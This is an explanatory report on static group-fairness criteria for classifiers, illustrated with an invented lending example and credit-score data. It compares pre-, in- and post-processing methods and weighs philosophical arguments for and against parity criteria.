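# Static fairness criteria in machine classification and their effect on people's long-term welfare

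## Scores, thresholds and the main definitions of group fairness

A classifier is a rule that sorts people or things into categories using information about them. Banks use classifiers to decide who gets a loan, employers to screen job applicants, colleges to rank candidates, and courts to estimate who will reoffend. Many of these rules now come from machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past records that went with good or bad outcomes and applies them to new people. The rates of favorable and unfavorable decisions often differ between groups that discrimination law protects, such as those defined by race or sex. Researchers have proposed dozens of statistical tests, known as fairness criteria, for whether a classifier treats such groups alike.

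Most of these tests use a single dataset, which describes the population at one moment. But the decisions then change that population. Loans affect people's debt and wealth, and admissions affect who gets an education. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) noted that the designers of fairness criteria clearly intended them to protect disadvantaged groups but often gave no rigorous argument that they do. A criterion could be fully satisfied when decisions are made and still leave the protected group worse off a year later.

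### A decision-maker, two groups and a score

In the standard set-up, a decision-maker such as a bank selects or rejects applicants from two groups, A and B, where A is the disadvantaged group. Each applicant has a score that summarises how likely they are to succeed if selected; in lending, success means repaying. The success probability at a given score is the chance that an applicant with that score succeeds if selected. Liu and colleagues assume that this chance depends only on the score, so two people with the same score are equally likely to succeed whichever group they belong to.

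The bank then picks a threshold and selects everyone who scores above it. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) explain in the textbook chapter *Classification* that statistical decision theory shows the best classifier is generally a threshold on a risk score, with its position set by the costs of the two kinds of mistake. The score need not come from machine learning. For example, a doctor who treats everyone with a body mass index above 30 as at risk of diabetes is using a threshold on a score, although this rule may not be very accurate.

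Comparing the decision with what the applicant does, or would have done, gives four possibilities. A true positive is someone the bank selects who succeeds, and a false positive is someone it selects who fails. A false negative is someone it turns away who would have succeeded, and a true negative is someone it turns away who would have failed. "Positive" here always refers to the favourable decision or the good outcome. Some authors writing about loans use it for a default instead, which swaps false positives and false negatives and causes much confusion.

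These counts give four rates for each group. The selection rate is the share of members who receive the favourable decision, and the base rate is the share who would succeed if the bank selected everyone. The true positive rate is the share selected among members who would succeed, and the false positive rate is the share selected among members who would fail. The denominators of the last two rates include rejected people, whose behaviour a real bank never observes but whose outcomes are specified in an invented population.

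### An invented population of borrowers

Suppose scores come in four bands, with success probabilities of 0.9, 0.75, 0.6 and 0.4. Group A makes up 18% of the population and group B the other 82%. A repaid loan earns the bank 1 unit and a default costs it 4.

| Success probability | People per 100 in group A | People per 100 in group B | Bank's expected gain per loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 60 | +0.50 |
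| 0.75 | 10 | 20 | −0.25 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 10 | −1.00 |
| 0.4 | 60 | 10 | −2.00 |

The last column is calculated from the bank's average gain on a loan. A loan to someone with success probability p earns 1 × p and loses 4 × (1 − p) on average, for a net gain of 5p − 4, which is zero at the bank's break-even point of p = 0.8. The four-to-one ratio of loss to gain is similar to those researchers use. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) modelled a lender that breaks even at 82%, which makes a bad loan about 4.6 times as costly as a missed good one, and Barocas and colleagues used a ratio of six for illustration.

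A bank that maximises its own gain with no fairness constraint therefore lends only to the top band, using the same cut-off for both groups. The expected results per 100 people are as follows. Some include halves because they are averages.

| Per 100 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Gets a loan and repays | 9 | 54 |
| Gets a loan and defaults | 1 | 6 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 43.5 | 25 |
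| Refused, would have defaulted | 46.5 | 15 |
| Base rate | 52.5% | 79% |
| Selection rate | 10% | 60% |
| True positive rate | 17.1% | 68.4% |
| False positive rate | 2.1% | 28.6% |

The true positive rate in group A is 17.1%. The bank would expect 9 + 7.5 + 12 + 24 = 52.5 people to repay if it lent to everyone in the group, but it lends only to the top band, where 9 repay. In group B the rate is 54 out of 79, or 68.4%. The bank earns 5 units per 100 members of A and 30 per 100 members of B, or 25.5 per 100 people across the whole population.

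### Four definitions

The bank in this example ignores group membership, and the selection rates still differ by a factor of six. Hiding the group label from a classifier does not guarantee equal treatment, because the classifier can reconstruct the label from the remaining features. Barocas and colleagues give the example of browsing history. Visiting a particular website is only weakly correlated with being female, but many such signals together can predict a person's sex quite accurately. Fairness criteria therefore mostly concern the pattern of decisions, regardless of what information went into them.

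Let G be a person's group, R the score, D the decision (1 for selected, 0 for rejected) and Y the outcome (1 if the person would succeed, 0 if not). Then P(D = 1 | G = A) is the probability that a member of group A is selected.

Demographic parity means equal selection rates across groups:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

In machine learning the idea goes back to a 2009 paper by Toon Calders, Faisal Kamiran and Mykola Pechenizkiy, though Richard Darlington had stated a version of it for educational tests in 1971. A looser variant, based on the "80 percent rule" in American discussions of discrimination law, requires only that the ratio of the two rates be at least 0.8. The invented bank has a ratio of one sixth, so it fails both versions.

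The outcome Y appears nowhere in that formula, which has an odd consequence. A bank could lend to the 60 best prospects in every 100 members of B and to 60 members of A drawn by lot. Selection rates would match exactly, while 54 of the first 60 borrowers and only about 31 or 32 of the second would repay. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues had raised this objection to demographic parity in 2012, and Hardt and colleagues answered it by bringing the outcome into the definition. Their criterion of equal opportunity means equal true positive rates:

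P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

In lending, equal opportunity means that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in either group. It places no condition on people who would default. A bank with perfect foresight would lend to exactly those who will repay, 52.5 in every 100 members of A and 79 in every 100 of B. This violates demographic parity because the approval rates differ, but it satisfies equal opportunity because the true positive rate is 100% in both groups. The bank in the example lacks this foresight and fails equal opportunity, because a member of B who would repay is about four times as likely to get a loan as a member of A who would repay.

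Equalized odds, from the same 2016 paper, is stricter. It requires equal true positive rates and also equal false positive rates:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and y = 1

Muhammad Bilal Zafar and colleagues independently developed the same criteria under different names. The invented bank fails both parts of this criterion, because it lends to 28.6% of would-be defaulters in B and 2.1% of those in A.

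Calibration conditions on the score rather than the outcome. It requires that people with the same score succeed equally often, whichever group they belong to.

P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = B), for every score r

This is the oldest of the four ideas. Anne Cleary proposed a close relative in a 1966 study of bias in the Scholastic Aptitude Test. By her criterion, a test was unbiased if knowing a student's group did not improve a linear prediction of the outcome from the score. Many authors also require the score to be a literal probability, so that 75% of people with a score of 0.75 succeed. This matters little, since scores that meet the weaker version can be relabelled to meet the stronger one.

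Calibration also arises more easily than the other three. Barocas and colleagues trained a standard model to predict income from census data for California, Texas and Florida. They imposed no fairness constraint, and the scores were still close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. A model that predicts well already uses whatever group membership adds to the prediction, provided it can detect the group from the data. Hardt and colleagues therefore treat calibration as a sign that a score makes full use of group membership, and do not count it as a protection against discrimination.

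The invented score is calibrated by construction. In the top band, nine in ten people repay in both group A and group B, and the two groups also have matching repayment rates within each lower band. Both parity criteria still fail, because 60 in every 100 members of B are above the break-even point but only 10 in every 100 members of A are (see the first table), so a single cut-off passes very different shares of the two groups. This failure is not specific to the chosen numbers, since the criteria generally conflict with one another when base rates differ.

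### What makes a criterion static

Each of the four criteria is a property of one joint distribution. With two groups, two outcomes and two decisions there are eight combinations, and the joint distribution gives the fraction of people in each. In the invented population, for example, 1.62% of all people belong to A, get a loan and repay, 7.83% belong to A and would have repaid but are refused, and 44.28% belong to B, get a loan and repay. The eight numbers are enough to determine whether demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalized odds holds. Calibration works the same way, with the score in place of the decision.

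In this report, a static criterion is a fairness test computed on one dataset at one moment, without accounting for what the decisions change. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria "oblivious", and Barocas and colleagues call a slightly wider class "observational".

These definitions leave out time in two ways. First, they treat the outcome Y as a fixed fact about each person, which the decision cannot influence. Barocas and colleagues point out that this assumption often fails. For example, a school may offer extra help to a student it predicts will drop out, and the student then stays. Second, the definitions use a fixed probability distribution, but lending changes the population of borrowers. Repayment may raise a borrower's credit score and default may lower it, but none of the formulas above includes a term for either change.

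Banks in two towns could produce the same eight numbers even if a default costs the borrower a small fee in the first town and shuts the borrower out of credit for years in the second. Both banks would satisfy exactly the same parity criteria, although the same lending rule could do far more damage in the second town.

Static criteria also leave out the past. Hardt and colleagues prove this by constructing two scenarios. In one, the best predictor of repayment adjusts each person's score according to group membership, or a stand-in for it such as the language spoken at home. In the other, the best predictor is wealth, which differs between the groups and itself determines the chance of repayment. Many people would object to the first predictor but accept the second. Both scenarios produce the same joint distribution of group, outcome and score, so no static test can distinguish them.

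The narrowness of static criteria has practical advantages. An outsider can check them from a sample of decisions and outcomes, without a theory of cause and effect or access to the model, which companies often keep secret. Hardt and colleagues, who proposed equal opportunity, wrote that satisfying the criterion does not conclusively prove fairness, nor does violating it prove unfairness. They offered it as a way to find problems that deserve a closer look. Problems start when a decision-maker treats such a measurement as a target, because meeting the target means changing who gets selected.

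### The 2003 credit-score data

Much of the research on this question uses one real dataset, which comes from the Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007). The US Congress had ordered a study in 2003 of how credit scoring affects different groups. For the first time, Board staff linked a large national sample of credit records to demographic information from the Social Security Administration. The records came from TransUnion, one of the three national credit-reporting agencies, and covered 301,536 people in June 2003, with an update in December 2004. Hardt and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both describe the sample as 301,536 scores, but about a fifth of the people in it had no score. The Board found that Black people, younger people and residents of poorer areas were less likely to have one. Barocas and colleagues count 174,047 people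 with both a score and a known outcome in the four racial or ethnic groups they compare.

The score is TransUnion's TransRisk score, which the Federal Reserve Board converted to a ranking from 0 to 100. Group averages were 54.8 for Asian people, 54.0 for non-Hispanic white people, 38.2 for Hispanic people and 25.6 for Black people. A person is usually counted as having a bad outcome if, over the following 18 months, they fell 90 days or more behind on any account or acquired a new collection account or public record. By that measure, 28% of people had a bad outcome. This is a much stricter standard than repaying one new loan. At a common cut-off for prime-rate loans, Hardt and colleagues put the default rate on any account at 18% and the rate on individual new loans at about 2%. The score is only roughly calibrated. Based on scores alone, 60.3% of Black people in the sample would be expected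 to have a bad outcome, but 65.9% did.

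## How a fairness criterion is built into a classifier

A lender that wants to meet one of these criteria can act on the training data, the training procedure, or the finished score. Researchers call these approaches pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing. They differ in what they guarantee and in when the lender has to know an applicant's group.

### Before training: reweighing the examples

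Reweighing leaves every training record as it is and changes how much each one counts. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, gave a record from group g with label y the weight

W(g, y) = P(G = g) × P(Y = y) / P(G = g, Y = y)

The numerator is the share of records that would have group g and label y if group and label were independent, and the denominator is the share that actually have both. In their example, five men and five women apply for jobs, and employers accept four of the men and two of the women. If sex and acceptance were independent, accepted women would make up 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the records. They actually make up 20%, so each gets a weight of 30/20 = 1.5. Rejected women each get 0.67, accepted men each get 0.75, and the one rejected man gets 2. In the weighted data, each sex has three acceptances and two rejections,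 and any learning algorithm that accepts weights can train on it. For algorithms that don't accept weights, the same ratios determine how many records to duplicate or drop.

Deleting the group label is simpler, but it does little to reduce the gap in predictions between groups. On US census data, the share of people a decision tree predicted to have high incomes was 16.5 percentage points higher for men than for women with sex as an input, and 16.7 points higher without it. A variant of the sampling method, which duplicates and drops the most borderline records, cut the gap to 3.3 points and lowered accuracy from 86.1% to 84.3%.

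However, reweighing guarantees nothing about the final decisions, as the invented population of borrowers from the previous section shows. The weights are 1.41 for members of A who would repay and 0.54 for those who would default, against 0.94 and 1.23 in B. The weighted repayment rate is then 74.2% in both groups. But a model trained with only the score band as input still estimates a repayment rate above the bank's break-even point of 0.8 for the top band alone, so the selection rates stay at 10% in A and 60% in B. If group is also an input, the model's estimate for A's second band is 0.89, and A's selection rate rises to 20%. The selection rates still differ because the weights equalise only the average repayment rate, and selection depends on how many people in each group are above the cut-off. The weights also distort the model's estimates, since the true repayment rate in A's second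 band is 0.75, not 0.89. This distortion is easier to defend when the labels record biased past decisions, as in hiring, than when they record actual repayment.

### During training: constraints with adjustable prices

Training normally looks for the classifier h with the lowest error. In-processing restricts the search to classifiers that come close enough to the criterion. For demographic parity with a permitted gap of ε, the problem is:

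minimise err(h) subject to |P(D = 1 | G = g) − P(D = 1)| ≤ ε for every group g

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, showed how to solve this with ordinary learning algorithms. They first write each absolute value as two constraints, one for a selection rate that is too high and one for a rate that is too low. They then combine error and constraints in a single expression, the Lagrangian:

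L(h, λ) = err(h) + Σ λₖ × (gapₖ − ε)

Each multiplier λₖ is zero or more and sets how heavily L penalizes violations of constraint k. The solution is a saddle point, where changing the classifier alone cannot lower L and changing the multipliers alone cannot raise it. Agarwal and colleagues treat the search for this point as a game between one player who picks classifiers and another who sets the multipliers.

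1. Start with equal prices on all the constraints.
2. Train a classifier to minimise total cost at the current prices. Rejecting someone who would succeed costs 1. Selecting someone who would fail also costs 1. Selecting anyone carries a further adjustment, which is a discount for a group with too low a selection rate and a surcharge for a group with too high a rate.
3. Measure the new classifier's gaps and raise the prices of the constraints it breaks relative to the others.
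4. Repeat, averaging the classifiers and the prices over the rounds, until neither player could gain more than a small tolerance by switching.

The algorithm returns a randomised classifier, which draws one of the trained classifiers at random for each decision. Randomisation makes the error and the fairness gaps linear in the mixing proportions, so a saddle point is guaranteed to exist. With k groups and demographic parity, the algorithm needs at most 16B² log(2k + 1)/ν² rounds, where B is a cap on the sum of the Lagrange multipliers and ν is the tolerance.

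Step 2 is ordinary training on weighted examples, some of them with flipped labels. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of information sheets on such methods, notes that the underlying algorithm only has to fit a model and make predictions. Each round therefore resembles reweighing, except that the weights depend on the decisions of earlier classifiers. The method can handle demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, but not calibration, because calibration compares people with the same score, and which people share a score depends on the classifier.

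A cruder and very common approach is to minimise err(h) + c × gap, with the coefficient c fixed in advance. The coefficient determines how error is weighed against the gap but does not set the size of the gap, so developers have to retrain repeatedly to find a value that gives the gap they want. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, compared this approach with adjusting the coefficient during training. Their task required an average predicted probability of at least 70% for one class, which is a constraint on a rate but not on a gap between groups. They tried 20 fixed coefficients spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or less, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. When the coefficient was adjusted during training, 15 of 20 step sizes on the same grid reached the target, at 84% accuracy against 74% for the nearest fixed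 coefficient. They acknowledge that a finer grid might have found a suitable fixed coefficient. In some problems none exists, because a small change in the coefficient can shift the minimum from a rule with too large a gap to one with a smaller gap than required, skipping the best rule at the required gap. They consider fixed penalties suitable for preferences but not for firm requirements.

Some neural networks can enforce the constraint in their final layer. In *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026), such networks classified images from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with 82% to 91% accuracy. When trained with a penalty instead, the same networks reached only 50% to 71%, though a badly set penalty may partly explain the low accuracy.

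### After training: a threshold for each group

Post-processing keeps the score and changes the cut-offs. Hardt and colleagues explain it with an ROC curve, a graph with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. Each cut-off gives one point on a group's curve. As the cut-off falls from the highest score to the lowest, the point moves from the bottom left corner, where nobody is selected, to the top right, where everyone is. The better the score predicts outcomes within the group, the closer the curve comes to the top left corner.

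Equal opportunity requires the two groups to have the same true positive rate, which is the height on this graph. A horizontal line at any height crosses both curves, and each crossing gives one group's cut-off. If the score is fine-grained, one fixed cut-off per group is enough. The decision-maker's loss in each group is a convex function of the true positive rate, so a simple numerical search finds the best rate.

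Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. The groups' ROC curves may meet only at the corners, or at a point that suits the decision-maker badly. Hardt and colleagues therefore allow a randomised threshold, which selects everyone above an upper cut-off, nobody below a lower one, and people in between with a fixed probability. This can reach any point on the straight line between two points on a group's curve. The points available to both groups are those under both curves, so the best common point is on whichever curve is lower there. A group whose outcomes the score predicts better may therefore receive decisions as inaccurate as the other group's.

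Hardt and colleagues also proved that post-processing is optimal when the score is the true probability of success given everything known about a person. In that case, no classifier that meets the criterion does better than the best one derived from the score and the group label. For an imperfect score, the extra expected loss is at most 2√2 × d, where d is the largest difference, across all cut-offs, groups and outcomes, between the share of people above the cut-off under the imperfect score and the share under the ideal one.

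### The lending example under each criterion

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) notes that the best rule under demographic parity or equal opportunity always uses group-specific thresholds. The hypothetical bank can therefore find its best rule by lowering both thresholds together for as long as each step increases its profit.

Under demographic parity, raising the common selection rate by one percentage point adds one loan per 100 members of each group. Because A makes up 18% of the population and B 82%, that is 0.18 more loans to A and 0.82 more to B per 100 people overall. The change in profit is the sum of these two numbers, each multiplied by the expected gain per loan in the band the bank has reached in that group.

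| Common selection rate | Change from A | Change from B | Net change per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | +0.09 | +0.41 | +0.50 |
| 10–20% | −0.045 | +0.41 | +0.365 |
| 20–40% | −0.18 | +0.41 | +0.23 |
| 40–60% | −0.36 | +0.41 | +0.05 |
| 60–80% | −0.36 | −0.205 | −0.565 |

The bank stops at 60%. Between 40% and 60%, it loses 2 units on each extra loan in A, but A is small enough that the gains in B barely outweigh the losses. In A, it lends to all 40 people in the upper three bands and to 20 of the 60 in the lowest band. It chooses the 20 by lot because everyone in that band has the same score.

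The Lagrangian leads to the same rule. Suppose it adds 2 units to the value of each loan in A and subtracts 0.44 from the value of each loan in B, so that the adjustments cancel out across the population. Lending to A's lowest band then breaks even, and in B only the top band is still worth lending to. No other adjustments would make the bank choose 60% in both groups.

Equal opportunity compares the groups by borrowers who repay rather than by all borrowers. To raise the common true positive rate by one point, the bank needs 0.525 more repaying borrowers per 100 members of A and 0.79 per 100 members of B. In B's top band this takes 0.79 / 0.9 = 0.88 loans, which earn 0.44 units, or 0.36 when weighted by B's share of the population. In A's third band it takes 0.525 / 0.6 = 0.875 loans, which lose 0.16 when weighted by A's share, so the bank gains 0.20 overall. In A's lowest band it would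 take 1.31 loans and lose 0.47 after weighting, more than the gain in B.

So the bank stops at the end of A's third band. It lends to 40% of A, and the true positive rate is 28.5 / 52.5 = 54.3%. To match this rate in B, it needs 0.543 × 79 = 42.9 repaying borrowers per 100 people, which takes 42.9 / 0.9 = 47.7 loans, down from 60 with no constraint. For every 100 members of B, the bank now turns away about 12 who have a 0.9 chance of repaying, while lending to members of A whose chance is 0.6.

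For equalized odds, the two ROC curves happen to cross at the bank's best common point, where the false positive rate is 20.7% and the true positive rate is 49.5%. Beyond it, each additional percentage point of false positive rate adds 1.36 percentage points of true positive rate, but the bank needs 1.39 to break even.

| Rule | Selection rate, A / B | True positive rate, A / B | False positive rate, A / B |
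|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 10% / 60% | 17.1% / 68.4% | 2.1% / 28.6% |
| Demographic parity | 60% / 60% | 69.5% / 68.4% | 49.5% / 28.6% |
| Equal opportunity | 40% / 47.7% | 54.3% / 54.3% | 24.2% / 22.7% |
| Equalized odds | 35.8% / 43.5% | 49.5% / 49.5% | 20.7% / 20.7% |

All three constraints reduce the bank's profit. Demographic parity multiplies lending to A by six and leaves lending to B unchanged. The other two constraints raise lending to A by less and cut lending to B.

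### What each method needs, and how they compare

| Method | Group label in training | Group label at decision time | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Yes | No | Retrain once |
| Reductions | Yes | No | Retrain many times |
| Group thresholds | Yes, to set the cut-offs | Yes | Scores only |

The main practical objection to thresholds is that they require a group label at decision time. The lender may not have the label, and Kamiran and Calders warned that using it can expose a decision-maker to legal claims of reverse discrimination.

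Early tests seemed to favour in-processing on accuracy as well. Agarwal and colleagues compared the methods on four datasets covering income, reoffending, bar exams and occupations. Their algorithm matched or beat the others, within statistical error. Reweighing often left large gaps between groups, while post-processing removed the gaps almost entirely but sometimes made more errors than their algorithm at a similar gap.

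Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argued that comparisons of this kind often required exactly equal error rates from post-processing while allowing other methods a small gap, and that the methods started from models of different quality. To correct for the difference in quality, they took each fairness-trained model and reset its cut-offs to maximise accuracy with no constraint, which they call unprocessing. They then post-processed the most accurate model to every level of equalized odds violation, using a linear program that allows approximate equality. Across 11,000 trained models and six datasets, the post-processed model matched or beat every alternative at every level. The reductions method also took about ten times as long to train as the model it was built on.

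Cruz and Hardt's result is strong evidence for thresholds on tabular data such as census records, where standard models probably come close to the true probabilities and the theorem of Hardt and colleagues applies. They did not test images or text, and their result does not help a lender that cannot use group membership when it decides. On three of the five main datasets, the most accurate model came from a fairness method, so such methods sometimes produced the better score.

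Results from newer benchmarks are more mixed. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) covers eight evaluations in areas from criminal justice to farm lending. Where groups' selection rates started more than 20 points apart, setting a separate threshold for each group narrowed the gap in 9 of 14 cases. Where they started less than 5 points apart, it widened the gap in 3 of 4. In the five large-gap cases where the thresholds had failed, they narrowed the gap after the researchers either required a minimum group size or fitted the thresholds on separate data. This suggests that those failures were due more to noisy estimates than to the method.

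The ranking also depends on what a benchmark measures. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) tested models trained on privacy-protected synthetic data and found that pre-processing and post-processing removed more of the gap than in-processing did. Among the in-processing methods, the reductions algorithm made smaller corrections but balanced fairness and accuracy best. *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (2026) compared whole trade-off curves and found that in-processing performed better than the pre-processing method the paper proposed. Pre-processing still suits an organisation that publishes data but cannot control the models others will train on it.

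Combining methods seems to add little. In *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026), in-processing followed by post-processing usually gave results between those of the two methods used alone. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) found that conventional methods consistently outperformed those that prompt a language model to classify tabular records. *Bias Begins with Data* (2025) assembled 136 test scenarios because small choices in preparing the data can change fairness results considerably, so it makes sense for a lender to test the candidate methods on its own records.

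### Whether the constraint holds for new people

A classifier can meet a criterion exactly on its training data and miss it on new applicants from the same population. Agarwal and colleagues proved that, for most common types of model, the additional gap on new applicants shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples in the group. A group a quarter the size of another therefore has about twice the uncertainty. Equalized odds needs more data because it splits each group by outcome. In a sample of 10,000 people from the invented population, 1,800 would belong to A, and only 855 of those would default.

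*Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Laakom, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured this overfitting in neural networks trained on COMPAS, a dataset of American criminal defendants. Every method tested had a larger gap between groups on new data than on its training data, especially with small samples, and some fairness methods doubled this discrepancy relative to ordinary training. Filling each training batch with equal numbers from both groups helped. With 2,500 examples, it cut one method's gap between men and women on new data from 2.6 percentage points to 0.3, but another's only from 13.6 to 12.6. Cruz and Hardt had left COMPAS out of their study because its data collection had serious flaws, so these figures are better evidence about overfitting than about criminal justice.

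Another remedy is to hold some data back. In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) changed the two-player game so that one player fits the classifier on training data and the other enforces the constraints on a separate validation set. The constraints then held significantly better on new data. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) shows theoretically that the measured demographic parity gap carries over to the population if the classifier does not adapt too closely to its training sample and neither group is extremely small. These results all assume that new applicants come from the same population as the training data, but lending can change that population.

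## The case for equal rates at the moment of decision

Every fairness constraint cost the invented bank money, and none of them takes account of what a loan later does to the borrower. Defenders of parity criteria can accept both points. They argue that how a decision-maker treats people at the moment of decision matters in its own right, and that equal rates are a workable way to protect people at that moment. They disagree about which rate to equalise. Hardt and colleagues, for example, defend equal opportunity and reject demographic parity.

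### A refusal is a loss whatever follows

When a bank refuses someone a mortgage, that person does not get the house, and a forecast that their group's average credit score will be higher in two years does not make up for it. In the invented population, the unconstrained bank refuses 83% of the people in group A who would have repaid, but only 32% of those in group B.

The bank could answer that its score is equally accurate for both groups. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman (2020) argued that this kind of accuracy mainly concerns what to believe about a person, while fairness usually concerns what to do. In one of her examples, a baby is found in a house with a bat. The doctor thinks the baby is very unlikely to have rabies but recommends the injections anyway, because untreated rabies is fatal. The right action depends on how harmful each possible mistake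 would be, as well as on the evidence.

Hellman also gives figures for an imaginary exam. An A means almost the same thing for both sexes, since 75% of the women and 76% of the men who get one know the material. But of the students who know the material, 9% of the women get a C, compared with 58% of the men. A well-prepared man has an obvious complaint about this exam, whatever the grade does to his career.

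Legal scholars disagree about whether gains to other members of the group can outweigh such a complaint. Aziz Huq proposed judging criminal-justice algorithms by their total harms and benefits to a racial minority, including the benefits to members they protect from crime. Hellman thinks the morally relevant comparison is only between the people in each group whom the algorithm scores. On her view, a bank could not justify its treatment of creditworthy applicants in A by pointing to benefits for A as a whole. Data on later outcomes cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about what people owe one another.

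Loi, Herlitz and Heidari state the principle that people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have the same statistical prospects, whatever their race or sex. If the justifying feature is whether a person would repay, the principle leads to equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. If it is the chance of repayment given everything the bank can know, the principle leads to a single cut-off for everyone, and the gap between 83% and 32% is not an injustice. A defender of equal opportunity therefore has to explain why applicants can demand treatment based on whether they would repay, when nobody knows that yet.

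### Who pays for poor prediction

One answer is that the bank can partly control how much it knows. Hardt and colleagues argue that equal opportunity shifts the burden of uncertainty from the disadvantaged group to the decision-maker, who can respond by making better predictions.

The third score band in group A shows how equal opportunity shifts the burden of uncertainty from applicants who would repay to the bank. The band contains 20 of every 100 members, and the bank knows only that each has a 0.6 chance of repaying. With no constraint, the bank refuses all 20, including the 12 who would have repaid. Under equal opportunity, it lends to all 20, earning 12 units on the good loans and losing 32 on the eight bad ones, for a net loss of 20 units.

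Suppose the bank could buy data, perhaps records of rent payments, that revealed exactly which 12 would repay. The value of the data depends on the rule the bank has to follow:

| Rule | What the data let the bank do | Value per 100 members of A |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Make 12 good loans it would have refused | 12 units |
| Demographic parity | Replace 8 certain defaulters with 8 people from the lowest band | 16 units |
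| Equal opportunity | Avoid 8 defaults with no change in the true positive rate | 32 units |

If the data cost 20 units, only the bank under equal opportunity would buy them. Demographic parity gives a weaker incentive because the bank has to fill its quota of loans to A even after it learns who will default.

This argument is good where better data exist. It is weaker where repayment depends on events no lender could foresee, such as a later illness. The bank also has cheaper ways to comply. In the lending example, it cut its loans to group B, so part of the burden fell on other applicants. A bank could also satisfy equal opportunity by lending to nobody.

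The constraint also extends loans to people it is not meant to help. For every 100 members of A, it adds 19.5 borrowers who repay and 10.5 who default. The argument from refusal applies to those who repay, and whether the loan harms those who default is an empirical question.

### Past discrimination in scores and labels

The argument so far depends on the recorded outcomes being accurate. Suppose a firm trains a hiring model on biased managers' ratings of past employees. In both group A and group B, 60 of every 100 employees do good work. The managers give good ratings to all 60 in B but to only 30 of them in A. A model that predicts the ratings perfectly would select 60% of B and 30% of A. Its measured true positive rate would be 100% in both groups, so it would pass the equal opportunity test while rejecting half the good workers in A.

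Demographic parity would raise A's selection rate to 60%, the rate that unbiased records would have produced. It corrects the number of people selected, although the firm may still pick the wrong individuals. Biased labels thus reverse Hardt and colleagues' ranking of the two criteria. The case for equal selection rates is strongest where the outcome records someone's opinion, as in hiring, and weaker where it records whether a payment arrived.

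Accurate records raise a separate problem, which Hellman calls compounding injustice. Suppose prisoners who suffered abuse as children are more likely to reoffend, and a parole board counts the abuse against them. The prediction may be correct, but the board is using an injustice as a reason to burden the victim further. In lending, a family may have little wealth today because discrimination kept it from owning a home, and a bank that refuses it a loan for lack of wealth extends the effect of that discrimination.

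Hellman treats this as a reason to hesitate before using such data, but does not conclude that rates must be equal. Her caution seems right for credit. If past injustice has left someone with a 0.6 chance of repaying a loan, overlooking that injustice does not change the chance, and a default could leave the person even worse off.

### A standard that outsiders can check

Most people ultimately care about welfare, but a regulator who judged lenders by it would have to choose a measure of welfare and a period over which to count it. The regulator would also have to estimate what would have happened under a different rule. A lender could contest each of these for years while continuing to make loans.

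Measuring selection rates takes much less judgment. An auditor with 200 decisions from each group could estimate the hypothetical bank's 50-point gap to within about 8 points.

Demographic parity is the easiest static criterion to check because it only requires comparing selection rates. Equal opportunity compares true positive rates, so the auditor has to wait until borrowers repay or default, and also has to estimate how refused applicants would have behaved. That is still easier than verifying a forecast of wellbeing. But demographic parity ignores whether people succeed, so its ease of checking is a better reason to use selection rates as a warning sign than as a target.

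### Do unequal error rates prove unfairness?

Hellman proposes comparing the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate across groups, and treating a difference as a warning sign of possible unfairness, because the ratio reflects how a decision-maker weighs the two kinds of mistake. A jury that convicted black defendants on the balance of probabilities, but white defendants only when guilt was beyond reasonable doubt, would plainly be discriminating, and would tend to produce different ratios for the two groups.

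But a single standard can also produce different ratios. The invented bank uses one cut-off for everyone. In group B it wrongly refuses and wrongly approves people at similar rates, 32% and 29%. In group A its rate of wrongful refusals is 39 times its rate of wrongful approvals, only because fewer members of A have high scores. Hellman accepts this limitation. She treats unequal ratios as a reason to look harder at the data and the history behind them, not as proof of unfairness.

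The philosopher Brian Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, went further and argued that no parity criterion is a necessary condition of fairness. In his thought experiment, each person is randomly given a coin and assigned to one of two rooms. A label on each coin gives its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm reads the label and predicts heads if the chance is above one half. It does not use the room, and no other method could predict better.

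| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of heads on the label | 0.75 for 12 people, 0.125 for 8 | 0.6 for 10 people, 0.4 for 10 |
| Base rate (coin lands heads) | 50% | 50% |
| Selection rate (algorithm predicts heads) | 60% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |

The algorithm violates demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, although the base rates are equal. Hellman's ratio also differs, at 3 in room A and 1 in room B. Calibration is the only criterion on Hedden's list of eleven that must hold. The others fail because the coins in room A are mostly easy to predict and the coins in room B are close to 50/50. Yet nobody seems to have treated the people in room B unfairly.

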